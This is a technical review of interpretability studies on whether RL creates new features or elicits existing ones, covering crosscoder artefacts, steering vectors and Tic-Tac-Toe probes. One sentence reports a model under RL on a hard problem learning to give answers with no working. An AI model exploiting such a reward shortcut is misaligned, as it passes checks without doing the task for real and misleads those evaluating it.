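Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders extract many features from a model's activations, and the researcher then works out what each one represents and whether training changed it. A probe, by contrast, tests for a property the researcher chose in advance. In a controlled comparison, RL produced far fewer features specific to the trained model than SFT did. A study that followed a single RL run found that most of the early change was to the answer's format. It is still unclear whether RL ever creates new features, partly because these tools can make an old feature look new.

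### How the tools work

A transformer seems to represent far more things than its residual stream has numbers, so each number takes part in representing many of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to separate them. Its encoder turns an activation vector $h$ into a much longer list $z$ of feature activations, and its decoder rebuilds the vector from that list:

$$z = \text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}} z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

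TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error $\|h - \hat{h}\|^2$. Other SAEs keep every positive value but add a penalty on their sum (an L1 penalty). Either way, the network has to describe each activation with only a few features. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction in the residual stream, and researchers interpret a feature by reading the text on which it is most active. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used an SAE that describes a vector of 1,536 numbers with 32 active features from a dictionary of 12,288.

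Two separately trained SAEs number their features arbitrarily, so feature 2,026 in one has nothing to do with feature 2,026 in the other. A crosscoder avoids this problem by learning one dictionary for two models. Both models read the same text, the encoder combines their activations into a single list $f$, and each model has its own decoder. With $B$ for the base model and $T$ for the trained one, the loss is

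$$\|h^B - \hat{h}^B\|^2 + \|h^T - \hat{h}^T\|^2 + \beta \sum_k f_k \big(\|d_k^B\| + \|d_k^T\|\big)$$

where $d_k^B$ and $d_k^T$ are the directions that the two decoders use for feature $k$. If a feature helps to rebuild only one model's activations, the penalty shrinks its direction in the other model towards zero. Researchers therefore compare the lengths:

$$r_k = \frac{\|d_k^T\|}{\|d_k^B\| + \|d_k^T\|}$$

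Suppose a feature's direction is (0.2, −0.2) in the base model and (0.9, −0.3) in the trained one. Adding up absolute values gives lengths of 0.4 and 1.2, so the ratio of the trained model's length to the total is 1.2/1.6 = 0.75. A ratio of 0.5 means the models share the feature, a ratio near 1 means it is specific to the trained model, and a ratio near 0 means it is specific to the base model. The ratio depends only on length, so a feature whose two directions are equally long but quite different would still count as shared.

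### Fewer model-specific features after RL

Shi and colleagues used crosscoders to compare the Qwen models they had trained with SFT and RL on the same maths problems. They trained the crosscoders on middle-layer activations from 400 million tokens, half from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces and half from general text. Under both methods, most features had a ratio near 0.5. After SFT, a substantial number had a ratio above 0.8, with some close to 1. Others were near 0, as if SFT had dropped them. After RL, few features had ratios near 0 or 1.

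The same pattern appeared in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and in a crosscoder that covered the base, SFT and RL models together. For each feature in that crosscoder, the team divided each model's length by the sum of all three. For example, lengths of 0.4, 1.2 and 0.4 would attribute 60% of a feature to the SFT model.

This agrees with the smaller changes that other teams found in the weights and hidden states of RL models, but it has the same weakness, since SFT used a much higher learning rate than RL. The crosscoder's training text may also have favoured SFT features, because half of it consisted of long reasoning traces, the kind of text the SFT model had learned to write.

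A feature specific to the SFT model isn't necessarily the source of its better maths. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* also applied crosscoders to SFT, and concluded that it repurposes reasoning features the base model already has while suppressing some that only the base model uses. Preventing training from changing the shared features eliminated the gain in reasoning ability, while protecting the base-only features instead left the gain intact. On this account, SFT also elicits existing abilities, and the damage to base-only features is avoidable.

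Shi and colleagues next tracked how features changed during training. They saved each model five times, trained a separate crosscoder for each saved version, and listed the 50 features most specific to the trained model. Under SFT, many of the same features stayed on the list from early on. Under RL, consecutive lists shared almost no features until late in training. The team describes SFT as quickly settling on a fixed set of features and RL as continually reordering its features.

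The RL half of this result is doubtful because the comparison matches features by number across separately trained crosscoders, which the paper warns against. The high overlap for SFT suggests the numbering carried over to some extent, perhaps because the crosscoders started from the same random weights. But unrelated numbering would also produce the near-zero overlap found for RL. In a dictionary of 16,000 features, two random lists of 50 would share 0.16 features on average. And if nearly all of RL's features have a ratio close to 0.5, tiny differences determine which ones make the top 50. Training two crosscoders on the same saved model would show how much of the reordering is noise.

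### Old features that look new

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) shows that the L1 penalty can make a feature look specific to the trained model even when both models have it. The paper compares the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model before and after chat training, and identifies two ways this can happen.

In complete shrinkage, the base model has the feature but uses it more weakly than the trained model, and the penalty reduces the base model's contribution to zero. For example, a single active feature might contribute 3 units to the trained model's activation and 0.8 to the base model's. With $\beta = 2$, the crosscoder minimizes its loss by reducing each contribution by 1, or to zero if it is less than 1, which leaves 2 and 0. The ratio of the trained model's contribution to the total should be 3/3.8 = 0.79, but the crosscoder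 gives 1, so the feature seems to be absent from the base model.

In latent decoupling, the crosscoder uses different features to represent the same information in the two models. For example, it might use one feature for "Wait" at the start of a check in the trained model, but combine a "Wait" feature with a "new sentence" feature in the base model. The sparsity penalty can be the same either way, so training does not push the crosscoder toward using the same features for both models.

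To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues took the trained model's direction for each supposedly new feature and calculated what multiple of it best fitted each model's activations. The base model's multiple divided by the trained model's is near 0 for a feature specific to the trained model and near 1 for a feature both models use equally. Most of the 3,176 features that the L1 crosscoder had marked as specific to the chat model failed this test.

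They then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features across a batch of text and does not directly penalise the length of the directions. Most of its chat-specific features passed, and these features also affected the model's behaviour. The team added the most chat-specific half of the top features to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. Over the first nine tokens of an answer, this removed 50% of the KL divergence from the real chat model, while adding the least chat-specific half removed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the length ratio did not indicate which features affected behaviour. Later work such as *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) uses BatchTopK and checks features by steering.

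Shi and colleagues used the L1 loss and did not report Minder's test. The artefacts probably don't reverse their ranking of the two methods, because shrinkage makes a feature look absent from a model where it is only much weaker, and SFT presumably produces more of these large differences in strength than RL does. But their count of features that SFT adds or drops is probably too high. Minder and colleagues found similar artefacts in models fine-tuned with RL for reasoning and medical knowledge.

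### The "generalisation" features

Shi and colleagues also searched for features that might explain why RL on maths improved scores on other subjects. For each of their five multiple-choice tests, they took the questions that the base model got wrong and the RL model got right, and measured how much more active each feature was in the RL model at the final token. A feature qualified on a test if its increase was at least 20% of the largest increase, and they kept the features that qualified on all five tests. This left 50 features for the 4B model and 16 for the 7B model.

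They then set these features to zero in the RL models and to a high fixed value in the base models. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, again only on questions that the base model had failed and the RL model had solved. The researchers had not used the last two tests to choose the features.

| Test | Answer options | 4B RL, features off | 7B RL, features off | 4B base, features up | 7B base, features up |
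|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 4 | −46.2 | −21.9 | +36.3 | +12.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 5 | −43.9 | −24.4 | +36.0 | +24.4 |
| HeadQA | 4 or 5 | −21.2 | −23.8 | +21.2 | +14.3 |
| SciQ | 4 | −14.0 | −44.4 | +38.0 | +55.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | mostly 4 | −33.3 | −20.0 | +33.3 | +40.0 |
| LogiQA | 4 | −24.5 | −24.0 | +23.3 | +24.0 |
| PIQA | 2 | −17.6 | −11.8 | +28.2 | +32.9 |

The team concludes that these features cause RL's generalisation, but the choice of questions makes this hard to judge. The RL model starts at 100% on them and the base model at 0%, so any change from the intervention can only lower the RL model's score or raise the base model's.

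On a test with four options, the base model would gain 25 points if raising the features merely made it guess at random, and 33 points if it switched from its wrong answer to a random other one. Most of the gains in the table are around or below these levels. PIQA has only two options, so changing a wrong answer always makes it right, and a gain of 28 points shows only that 28% of the answers changed. The 7B model's gain of 55.6 points on SciQ is harder to explain this way.

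Shi and colleagues don't report a comparison with the same number of randomly chosen features, which would show how much of the effect comes from disturbance alone. They also don't give scores for whole tests, which would include questions that the base model had answered correctly and that the intervention might cause it to get wrong. This matters most where RL had brought little improvement. On ARC-Challenge, RL had raised the 7B model's score by less than a point, so unless the model gained very few correct answers, it must have lost nearly as many. The model was probably close to undecided on many of those questions, so any small disturbance could change its answer.

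Even if these features do control something, it may be how a model chooses between listed options rather than how it reasons, since all seven tests are multiple-choice. For the five original tests, the team used software that normally picks the option the model gives the highest probability, without letting it write out any reasoning. None of the interventions used maths problems, so they don't explain RL's lead in maths.

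### What "reasoning features" respond to

Many researchers look for reasoning features by selecting those that are more active on worked solutions than on ordinary text. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such features respond to reasoning or only to its typical wording. They chose the top 100 features in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, then inserted a few of the words that most strongly activate each feature into web text that contained no reasoning. Between 45% and 90% of the features became more active, though the effect was small for some.

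For the remaining features, a language model wrote ordinary text meant to activate them and reworded real reasoning to keep them from activating. None of the 248 features tested passed. The test was strict, because the language model had up to ten rounds to find a few counterexamples, and features for other abstract concepts might fail it too. Still, the result shows that a feature's association with reasoning text is weak evidence that it contributes to reasoning.

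Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect this. Suppose that reasoning text always activates one cue direction, such as the one for "wait", along with a varying part of size $b$ spread over $n$ other directions. With an L1 penalty of strength $\lambda$, the share of the varying part that an SAE keeps is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{n}}{2b}$$

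If $\lambda/b$ is 0.4, the limit is 48% for 25 directions and 5% for 100. The SAE can keep the cue while losing most of the variation around it. Real activations are more complicated than this model, but the model suggests that SAEs are better at finding changes in wording and format than changes in a computation spread across many directions. An RL study that finds mostly formatting features may therefore have missed changes of the second kind.

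### Following one RL run with a fixed dictionary

Du and colleagues avoided the numbering problem by training one SAE on activations pooled from the base model and all its RL checkpoints. Each feature therefore has the same direction throughout training, and only its activation can change. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps and measured the features at the last token of each problem, where every version of the model had read the same text, so differences in the answers could not affect the measurement.

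About ten features accounted for most of the change. RL strengthened features for arithmetic operators, the edges of LaTeX formulas, paragraph breaks and the start of a new solution step. It weakened features for the people, objects and units in the problem, and for connecting text. In a maths-trained base model, the weakened features included some for garbled characters and endless blank lines. About 86% of the total strengthening happened in the first 50 training steps.

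Du and colleagues ran their main analysis on layer 27 of 28, close to the output, where many features probably concern the next token. They also checked earlier layers and found less change. The largest change in any feature was more than four times as big at layer 27 as at layer 6.

To see how much formatting mattered, they graded each answer in two ways. The strict grader, like the reward in training, accepted a right answer only in the required format, while the lenient one accepted it in any format. In one example, the base model correctly calculated the answer, 7, but did not put it in the required tags, so the strict grader gave it no credit. The RL model did nearly the same arithmetic and added the tags.

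The researchers then added the directions of the strengthened features to the base model's residual stream at several strengths. The table gives the results in percent.

| Model | Right answer, required format | Right answer, any format | Used required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5.0 | 27.5 | 9.2 |
| Base, steering strength 5 | 7.5 | 25.0 | 31.7 |
| Base, steering strength 10 | 19.2 | 33.3 | 60.0 |
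| Base, steering strength 15 | 11.7 | 20.0 | 46.7 |
| Base, steering strength 20 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 3.3 |
| After RL | 17.5 | 30.8 | 53.3 |

At the best strength, steering matched the RL model, while random directions did not have the same effect. According to the paper's summary, steering recovered about 80% of RL's gain, but by these figures the steered model did slightly better than the RL model. This is good causal evidence that the features control the format of the answer. It reveals little about reasoning, because this RL run hardly improved reasoning. The scores are consistent with a test of 120 problems, in which case the RL model got only four more right than the base model. The base model also rarely used the required format, so there was unusually large room for formatting to improve.

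After the team restarted from a late checkpoint and trained for 2,000 more steps at a constant learning rate, the strict score and accuracy in any format both reached 40.8%. The base model's accuracy in any format was 30.0%, so the short run and the extra steps together added about 11 points. If the test again had 120 problems, this gain is less than two standard errors, which makes it suggestive but not strong evidence of better reasoning.

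#### Could the base model already solve them?

In a separate experiment with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Du and colleagues picked 29 GSM8K problems that the RL model solved but the base model got wrong when it always chose its most likely token. They then sampled 64 answers per problem from the base model. It solved all 29 problems at least once, and 23.5% of its answers were correct.

For these problems, RL clearly made existing successes more reliable. But the base model already succeeded on nearly a quarter of its attempts, so the check can't show whether RL would add anything on problems that the base model almost never solves. Even for problems of this kind, 29 successes out of 29 are consistent with the base model being unable to solve up to about 10% of them.

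Adding worked examples to the base model's prompt gave a similar result on easy problems but a different one on harder problems. On GSM8K, the examples raised the base model's score from 39.6% to 74.8%, compared with 76.0% for the RL model. On MATH-500, they raised it only from 36.0% to 45.2%, compared with 61.4% for the RL model. Prompting therefore recovered nearly all of RL's gain on GSM8K and about a third of it on MATH-500.

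#### Features for arithmetic

Du and colleagues also identified a small set of features that seems to be involved in arithmetic. They looked for features that were active in the base model's rare correct answers, responded to hard maths problems, grew stronger under RL and were prominent late in an answer. Switching them off in the RL model lowered its accuracy from 35.8% to 24.2% on GSM8K and from 20.8% to 11.7% on MATH-500. The model still wrote solutions that looked orderly, but it mixed up numbers. Its scores on tests of logic and general knowledge barely changed. Switching off a set of formatting features instead changed accuracy by less than 1 point, and switching off random sets of the same size had almost no effect.

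These controls make the result much stronger evidence than Shi and colleagues' interventions. It still doesn't show that RL created the features, since the team had selected them partly for being active in the base model. Forcing them to a high level in the base model raised its score by only 6 points, compared with about 34 from RL in the same test. The features faded over the course of an answer in the base model but stayed active throughout in the RL model. RL may have taught the model when to use them, which constantly forcing them to a high level can't imitate.

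The SAE's reconstructions also leave about 52% of the variation in the activations unexplained, so the SAE could miss a change in reasoning.

### Features that emerge during RL

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite, that RL builds reasoning features the base model doesn't have. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO and used a temporal SAE, a variant trained so that some features tend to stay steady from one token to the next. They followed its 24,576 features through 29 checkpoints, from step 2 to step 58. Thirteen features had reasoning scores that started near zero and rose steadily. One responds to the phrase that introduces the final boxed answer, another to "we can write" before a new equation, a third to the openings of steps such as "Determine the angles", and a fourth to verbs such as "test" and "start".

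Two aspects of the design weaken the claim that these features are new. The tracking began after two steps of RL, so it did not include the base model. The researchers also trained the SAE only on the final RL model, so its dictionary reflects what that model represents and may describe earlier versions badly.

A feature can be active and still have a reasoning score near zero. The score is roughly a feature's share of all activation on words associated with reasoning, minus its share on other words, so a feature that accounts for 0.1% of the activation on both kinds of word scores zero. A feature that detects "The final answer is" could also become more prominent just because the RL model writes that phrase more often.

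A better test would give the base model an answer written by the RL model and check whether the feature responds. If it did, RL would have changed how often the model uses the feature rather than created it. If it didn't, the feature might be new, but the base model could still hold the same information in another direction or spread over several features. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that crosscoders cannot distinguish a newly learned feature from an old one that has become active in different places. An SAE can therefore identify candidates for new features, but showing that one is new also requires searching the base model's raw activations for the same information.

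Training that produced more new features did not necessarily improve maths scores more. The researchers also trained models on only easy, medium or hard problems, graded by how many of 8 attempts the base model got right. Training on hard problems, which the base model had failed all 8 times, produced 35 features that emerged only under that training, compared with 5 for easy problems and 4 for medium ones. Yet the average score over five maths tests rose from 30.9 to only 31.9 after training on hard problems, compared with 38.1 after training on medium ones. Some of the features that grew stronger under hard training were superficial, such as those for the letters that label points in geometry. The model may also have learned shortcuts. In one run on a single hard problem, it learned to give the answer with no working, and its average answer length fell from 511 tokens to 46.

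### A check on raw activations in Tic-Tac-Toe

Tic-Tac-Toe has so few positions that researchers can list every one and compute the best move, which allows the kind of search missing from the maths studies. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (Nagar and Tan, 2026) used GRPO to teach small Qwen and Llama models to choose good moves. The trained models found the best move in 27% to 76% of positions, while untrained models forced into the same answer format did so in at most 8%.

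RL made some information more prominent in the model without adding any that probes could detect. Before RL, the main pattern in the SAE features from the best model's middle layers separated positions by whose turn it was. After RL, it separated them by how far the game had progressed, which suggested a large internal change. But probes could already read both facts perfectly from the base model's raw activations. For the strategic situation, such as whether the player must block, the probes' AUROC was 0.861 before RL and 0.856 after it.

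The reorganised middle layers did not seem to determine the move either. Replacing their activations with those from a similar board that had a different best move had no effect. When Nagar and Tan made the same replacement at layer 25 of 28, the model switched to that move in 66 of 100 cases, compared with 12 when the activations came from an unrelated board. Their SFT models failed to learn the task, so their results can't be used to compare SFT with RL. They also probed the model before it had written any reasoning, so the probes would miss anything RL had taught it to work out as it reasoned.

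## Rebuilding the trained model from the base model

Another way to find out what training added is to try to rebuild the trained model from the base model. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) added a few learned vectors to a base model's activations and measured how much of the trained model's accuracy this recovered. It recovered most of the accuracy for models trained with RL, but very little for distilled models. They concluded that RL teaches a model when to use skills it already has, while distillation teaches it new skills. The evidence is stronger for the claim about RL than for the claim about distillation.

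The paper first appeared in October 2025. The team changed both the method and the conclusion before publishing it at the 2026 ICML conference. The description below follows the later version unless otherwise noted.

### Sorting reasoning into categories

The method needs a list of the kinds of step a trained model takes. To make one, the researchers collected reasoning traces on 12,102 questions from MMLU-Pro, split them into about 430,000 sentences, averaged the model's activations over each sentence, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the averages. Sparse autoencoders usually have thousands of features, but this one had between 5 and 50, with at most three active per sentence, so it sorted the sentences into broad categories.

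Between 10 and 20 categories worked well. A language model read examples from each category and gave it a name, such as "Algebraic Manipulation Steps" or "Answer Declarations". One model had a category for legal findings, because MMLU-Pro includes law questions.

The categories were fairly stable. When the team retrained one dictionary of 15 categories with five random seeds, an average of 93% of the categories matched between any two runs. A person also named the same 15 categories without seeing the language model's names. The two sets of names matched fully for eight categories and partly for six.

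### Steering the base model

For each category, the team learned a steering vector, which makes a model behave in a certain way when added to its residual stream. The base model read the trained model's solutions, and the team picked out the disagreement positions, where the base model's top choice differed from the token the trained model had written. At a position with category $c$, the base model's activation $h$ at one layer becomes

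$$h' = h + \alpha_c(h)\, v_c$$

The vector $v_c$ is the same throughout a category. A small network computes the strength $\alpha_c(h)$ from the base model's activation. Training adjusts the vectors and this network to make the trained model's token more probable, without changing the base model's weights.

The rebuilt model, which the paper calls a hybrid, then answers new problems as follows:

1. Both models read the problem and the text so far.
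2. Where they disagree about the next token, the autoencoder reads the trained model's activations and picks a category.
3. The program adds that category's vector to the base model's activations, and the base model chooses the token.

In the token-swapping experiments, the trained model supplied actual words. Here it supplies only the kind of step to take and when to take it, so it cannot directly supply a number or a formula. A successful rebuild is therefore better evidence for elicitation than a successful swap.

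### Recovery for RL and distilled models

The RL models came from Open-Reasoner-Zero and the distilled ones from DeepSeek. A ninth model, QwQ-32B, was trained with SFT and then RL. The table shows the recovery rate, which is the percentage of the accuracy gap between the base and trained models that the hybrid closed. A negative rate means the hybrid did worse than the base model. The last column covers 1,000 other problems from the collection MATH500 was taken from.

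| Base model | Training | GSM8K | MATH500 | Other MATH problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | RL | 83.0 | 95.3 | 107.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | RL | 71.3 | 82.7 | 88.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RL | 87.8 | 49.7 | 49.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | RL | 93.6 | 59.8 | 49.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Distillation | −3.0 | 5.7 | −8.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distillation | −3.4 | 1.2 | −5.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distillation | 22.2 | 18.3 | 15.4 |
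| Qwen2.5-32B | Distillation | 31.8 | 14.8 | 12.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | SFT, then RL | 29.1 | 14.3 | 16.3 |

The RL models average 76%. The distilled models average about 8% over all three tests. The abstract of *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* gives 11% for the distilled models, which matches their average on GSM8K and MATH500.

Only the 32B models allow a direct comparison, because there the RL and distilled models share a base model. Their accuracy in percent was:

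| Test | Base | Hybrid, RL | RL model | Hybrid, distilled | Distilled model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 69 | 95.5 | 97.2 | 78.4 | 97.6 |
| MATH500 | 61 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 66.4 | 97.5 |
| Other MATH problems | 66 | 80.6 | 95.9 | 69.7 | 97.5 |

The RL hybrids also needed less steering. The program added a vector at 5% to 12% of tokens for the RL models and at 12% to 24% for the distilled ones.

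On the two harder tests, the hybrids for the 7B and 32B RL models closed only about half of the gap. Easy problems and small models therefore raise the 76% average a good deal. The 0.5B RL model scored only about 9 points higher than its base model on MATH500, so its hybrid needed few extra correct answers to close most of that gap.

One solution in the paper illustrates the effect of steering. The problem is to find the largest possible value of $|a|+|b|+|c|$ if $|ax^2+bx+c| \le 1$ for every $x$ from 0 to 1. The 32B base model got it wrong. When steered with the RL model's vectors, it first arrived at 1, wrote that this seemed too low, and tried $a=8$, $b=-8$, $c=1$, which gives the correct answer of 17. Steering led to a useful check and a well-chosen guess, but the model never proved that 17 was the maximum.

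### Four ablations

Adding any vector to a model's activations can change its answers. For example, Sahoo and colleagues found that adding two opposing vectors made a model's text incoherent every time, whether the vectors came from types of reasoning or were random. Venhoff and colleagues therefore removed parts of their method one at a time, using the 1.5B and 32B RL models. The table gives the average recovery on GSM8K and MATH500.

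| Version | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Full method | about 77% for both models |
| Learned vectors, but from a random category | 20% to 28% |
| Random vectors of the same length, right category | −28% and −13% |
| Random vectors and random category | −8% and −1% |
| Learned vectors at random positions | −8% for the 1.5B model, 28% for the 32B model |

The directions matter, since random ones made the base model worse. The choice of category and the timing also matter. But all four ablations used RL models, where the method works, so they can't show why it fails for distilled models.

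### Is it "when" for RL and "how" for distillation?

Venhoff and colleagues argue that RL rewards a model's own outputs, so the model learns to make better use of what it can already do. A distilled model has to imitate a teacher that may reason in ways the student can't, so it has to acquire new mechanisms. On this account, larger distilled models recover more because larger base models already know more of what the teacher does.

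Distillation improves some of the smaller models more than RL does, which leaves more for the vectors to recover. That doesn't explain the contrast at 32B, where the two trained models are almost equally far ahead of their base. The vectors also added more for RL in absolute terms, averaging about 16 percentage points across the models and tests, compared with 2 for distillation.

The choice of base models is a more serious problem. The two distilled models that recovered nothing started from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B, which none of the RL models used. Among the 32B models alone, the averages are 68% for RL and 20% for distillation. The difference is still large, but it is based on one pair of models.

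Differences in style could also explain some of this. The vectors are trained to predict the trained model's next token where it disagrees with the base model. The token-swapping studies suggest that a small push is usually enough to make the base model produce an RL model's token, while R1's style is further from the base model's. The same difference in style would also produce the much lower training loss that the paper reports for RL models' vectors and treats as independent support.

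QwQ-32B doesn't help separate the explanations, because it has both an SFT stage and long traces. An earlier abstract of *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* counted five RL models and four distilled ones, so it must have included QwQ among the RL models. With the final figures, that grouping would lower the RL average from 76% to 65%.

#### The base model's low starting score

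The base model's score depends heavily on the prompt. Without steering, Qwen2.5-32B scored 92.6% on GSM8K in the October version and about 69% in the final version. The team had switched to a bare question-and-answer prompt so that any reasoning would come from the steering vectors, while the trained models' prompts included an instruction to reason step by step. Changes in grading may explain some of the difference, but the prompt is the more likely cause of most of it.

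This weakens both halves of the conclusion. On GSM8K, the RL vectors raised the 32B base model from 69.5% to 95.5%, but a better prompt would probably produce most of that rise. The categories that fired most often are consistent with this. For the 32B RL model they were mainly calculation steps, and for the 0.5B model on GSM8K, a third were statements of the final answer. These are ordinary parts of a worked solution, which a bare prompt may fail to bring out.

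The problem is worse for distillation. The 32B hybrid reached 78.4%, well below the 92.6% that the same base model reached on its own. The base model evidently already had the ability to solve most of the problems the hybrid still got wrong, so a low recovery rate can't show that distillation had to add that ability.

The October results for distilled models were also much higher. With the same two models, the Llama hybrid gained 25.6 points on GSM8K in October, 56% of the gap, but lost 1.6 points under the final method. In the October abstract, Venhoff and colleagues reported recovery of up to 91% and described thinking models in general as learning when to use existing mechanisms. The October method gave the trained model more influence because it tried several continuations and used the trained model's probabilities to screen them.

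Some details look like failures of steering. For the 14B distilled model on MATH500, 82% of the steered tokens fell into one category, restating the problem. The distilled models scored above 90% within the 2,048-token limit set for all answers, but a base model steered into restating the problem could reach that limit before finishing. Venhoff and colleagues concede that low recovery may reflect how they learned the vectors rather than new mechanisms in the distilled models.

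#### Who supplies the timing

The trained model still runs alongside the base model and determines what kind of step comes next. But a category like "calculation step" doesn't include the calculation, which is a reason to think the vectors don't supply the correct answers. The paper instead argues that so few vectors, applied so rarely, can't contain enough information to produce correct answers. That argument is weaker because rare interventions can carry plenty of information, as with the token swaps.

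If choosing the next step well is itself a mathematical skill, then learning when to use each method is a large part of learning mathematics. For example, knowing when to split a problem into cases may be most of what separates a good solver from a poor one.

A reverse test would help. *Base Models Know How to Reason* adds behaviour to the base model, and one would also like to see what happens when an intervention removes it from the trained one. *Thinking Leakage* (2026) sets out a design of this kind for models such as Qwen3, which can answer with or without a thinking phase. It asks whether training the non-thinking mode improves it partly by switching thinking computation back on. Let $\theta_0$ and $\theta_1$ be the weights before and after training, and $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ the amount of thinking computation each version naturally uses. The design compares four accuracies:

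$$Y(\theta_0,\pi_0),\quad Y(\theta_0,\pi_1),\quad Y(\theta_1,\pi_0),\quad Y(\theta_1,\pi_1)$$

The first and last scores are measured without steering. The second comes from steering the old model up to the new level, and the third from steering the new model down to the old level. Suppose the old model scores 40% without steering and the new one scores 60%. If steering raises the old model to 58% and lowers the new one to 42%, nearly all the gain comes from the thinking computation. If the old model still rises to 58% but the new one only falls to 57%, training must also have added another way of reaching the same answers.

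#### A failed replication

In *Reproducibility Report*, a Stanford student project, Nasvytis (2025) tried to reproduce the October version with the smallest distilled model on 500 GSM8K problems. The original scores were 83.8% for the base model and 80.8% for both the hybrid and the distilled model. Nasvytis got 78.4% for the base model, 59.4% for the hybrid and 70.2% for the distilled model, even after improving the answer-extraction program. With the original program, the hybrid scored 51.8%.

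The hybrid therefore did far more damage than the paper reported. Nasvytis graded answers with a program rather than a language model, and the program may have missed some correct answers in unusual formats. The test also provides little evidence about the main claim, because the paper reported no recovery for this pair and the project included no RL model.

### Steering vectors trained with RL

In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) did without the trained model. They froze a model's weights, added one vector after each layer, and trained only those vectors with RL. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 28 layers and each vector has 1,536 numbers, so they trained 43,008 numbers in total. The table compares this method with RL on all the weights, for models trained and tested on the same kind of problem.

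| Model | GSM8K, before | Vectors | Full RL | MATH, before | Vectors | Full RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6 | 73.8 | 78.9 | 1.5 | 51.4 | 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3 | 79.9 | 86.5 | 28.7 | 65.3 | 70.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1 | 70.4 | 76.5 | 0.8 | 22.1 | 27.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.0 | 87.2 | 87.2 | 32.5 | 50.8 | 52.4 |

The starting scores are misleading because the reward counted only answers in a box, so much of the apparent gain comes from learning to write the box. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.6% on GSM8K here but 51.9% in Venhoff and colleagues' test. The comparison with full RL is more useful. The vectors were never more than 7 points behind full RL and sometimes scored higher, even counting tests where the training and test problems came from different sets.

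Sinii and colleagues take this as support for elicitation because they assume that a vector can only amplify features the model already has. That isn't necessarily true, since later layers process the shifted activations and could produce something new. But the vectors are the same at every token of every problem, so they hold no information about the particular problem and probably couldn't teach the model much mathematics.

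Constant pushes can't encode a schedule either, which is a problem for the idea that RL teaches the model when to take each step. After a constant push has changed the model's general tendencies, the base model must still work out from the context which step comes next. Some of the timing that Venhoff and colleagues took from the trained model may therefore have already been in the base model.

#### What the vectors do at different layers

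A second study, *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025), trained a single vector at one layer at a time. The scores are averages over six maths tests. The middle-layer vector is at layer 14 for Qwen and layer 9 for Llama, counting from zero.

| Version | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, random sampling | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| Base model, always the top token | 24.8 | 21.5 |
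| One vector at a middle layer | 40.0 | 24.7 |
| Vectors at all layers | 42.9 | 25.8 |
| Full RL | 43.8 | 26.4 |

Always taking the most likely token closes about a third of the gap between the base and RL-trained models for Qwen and two-thirds for Llama, without any training. At this sampling temperature, a good part of RL's effect on these models is to stop them from sampling bad tokens.

The vector at Qwen's last layer is the easiest to understand, because only the scores for the next token are computed after it. It raised the average to 29.4, mainly by making "To" more likely as the first word of the answer. Adding "To" to the prompt raised the untrained model's score by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain. For Llama, the word was "Step" and the effect was smaller. In the token-swapping experiments, forcing the answer to open with "Alright" helped in much the same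 way.

The vector brought a larger gain one layer earlier. In Qwen, it worked mostly through the last layer's MLP and left the attention patterns unchanged. It made words for work in progress more likely, such as "calculations" instead of "solution", along with line breaks and Python comment symbols. This may keep the model from finishing too early. In Llama, over half of the effect also bypassed attention, but the researchers could not trace the rest to any single head.

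Middle-layer vectors are among the most effective and the hardest to explain. By the time an early vector's effect reaches a later layer, it is almost at right angles to the vector trained there, so the early vector does not turn into the later ones as it passes through the network. Several different vectors can apparently produce a similar improvement, just as RL runs with unrelated weight changes can produce similar skill.

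Vectors trained on one model sometimes also improved related models. Vectors from Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the instruction-tuned version 94% of the gain that version got from its own vectors, while transfer in the other direction gave 38%. Vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct worse. The vectors seem to depend on how a particular model was trained as much as on mathematics.

### Backtracking and checking before RL

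People most often associate reasoning models with checking results and backtracking, which means giving up on one approach and trying another. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compared thinking models with instruction-tuned ones from seven families. Self-correction appeared in 21% to 55% of the thinking models' responses and in 3% to 15% of the instruction-tuned models'. Planning was about equally common in both on MATH-500. Post-training evidently makes some habits much more frequent, but the comparison doesn't separate the effects of RL from those of SFT.

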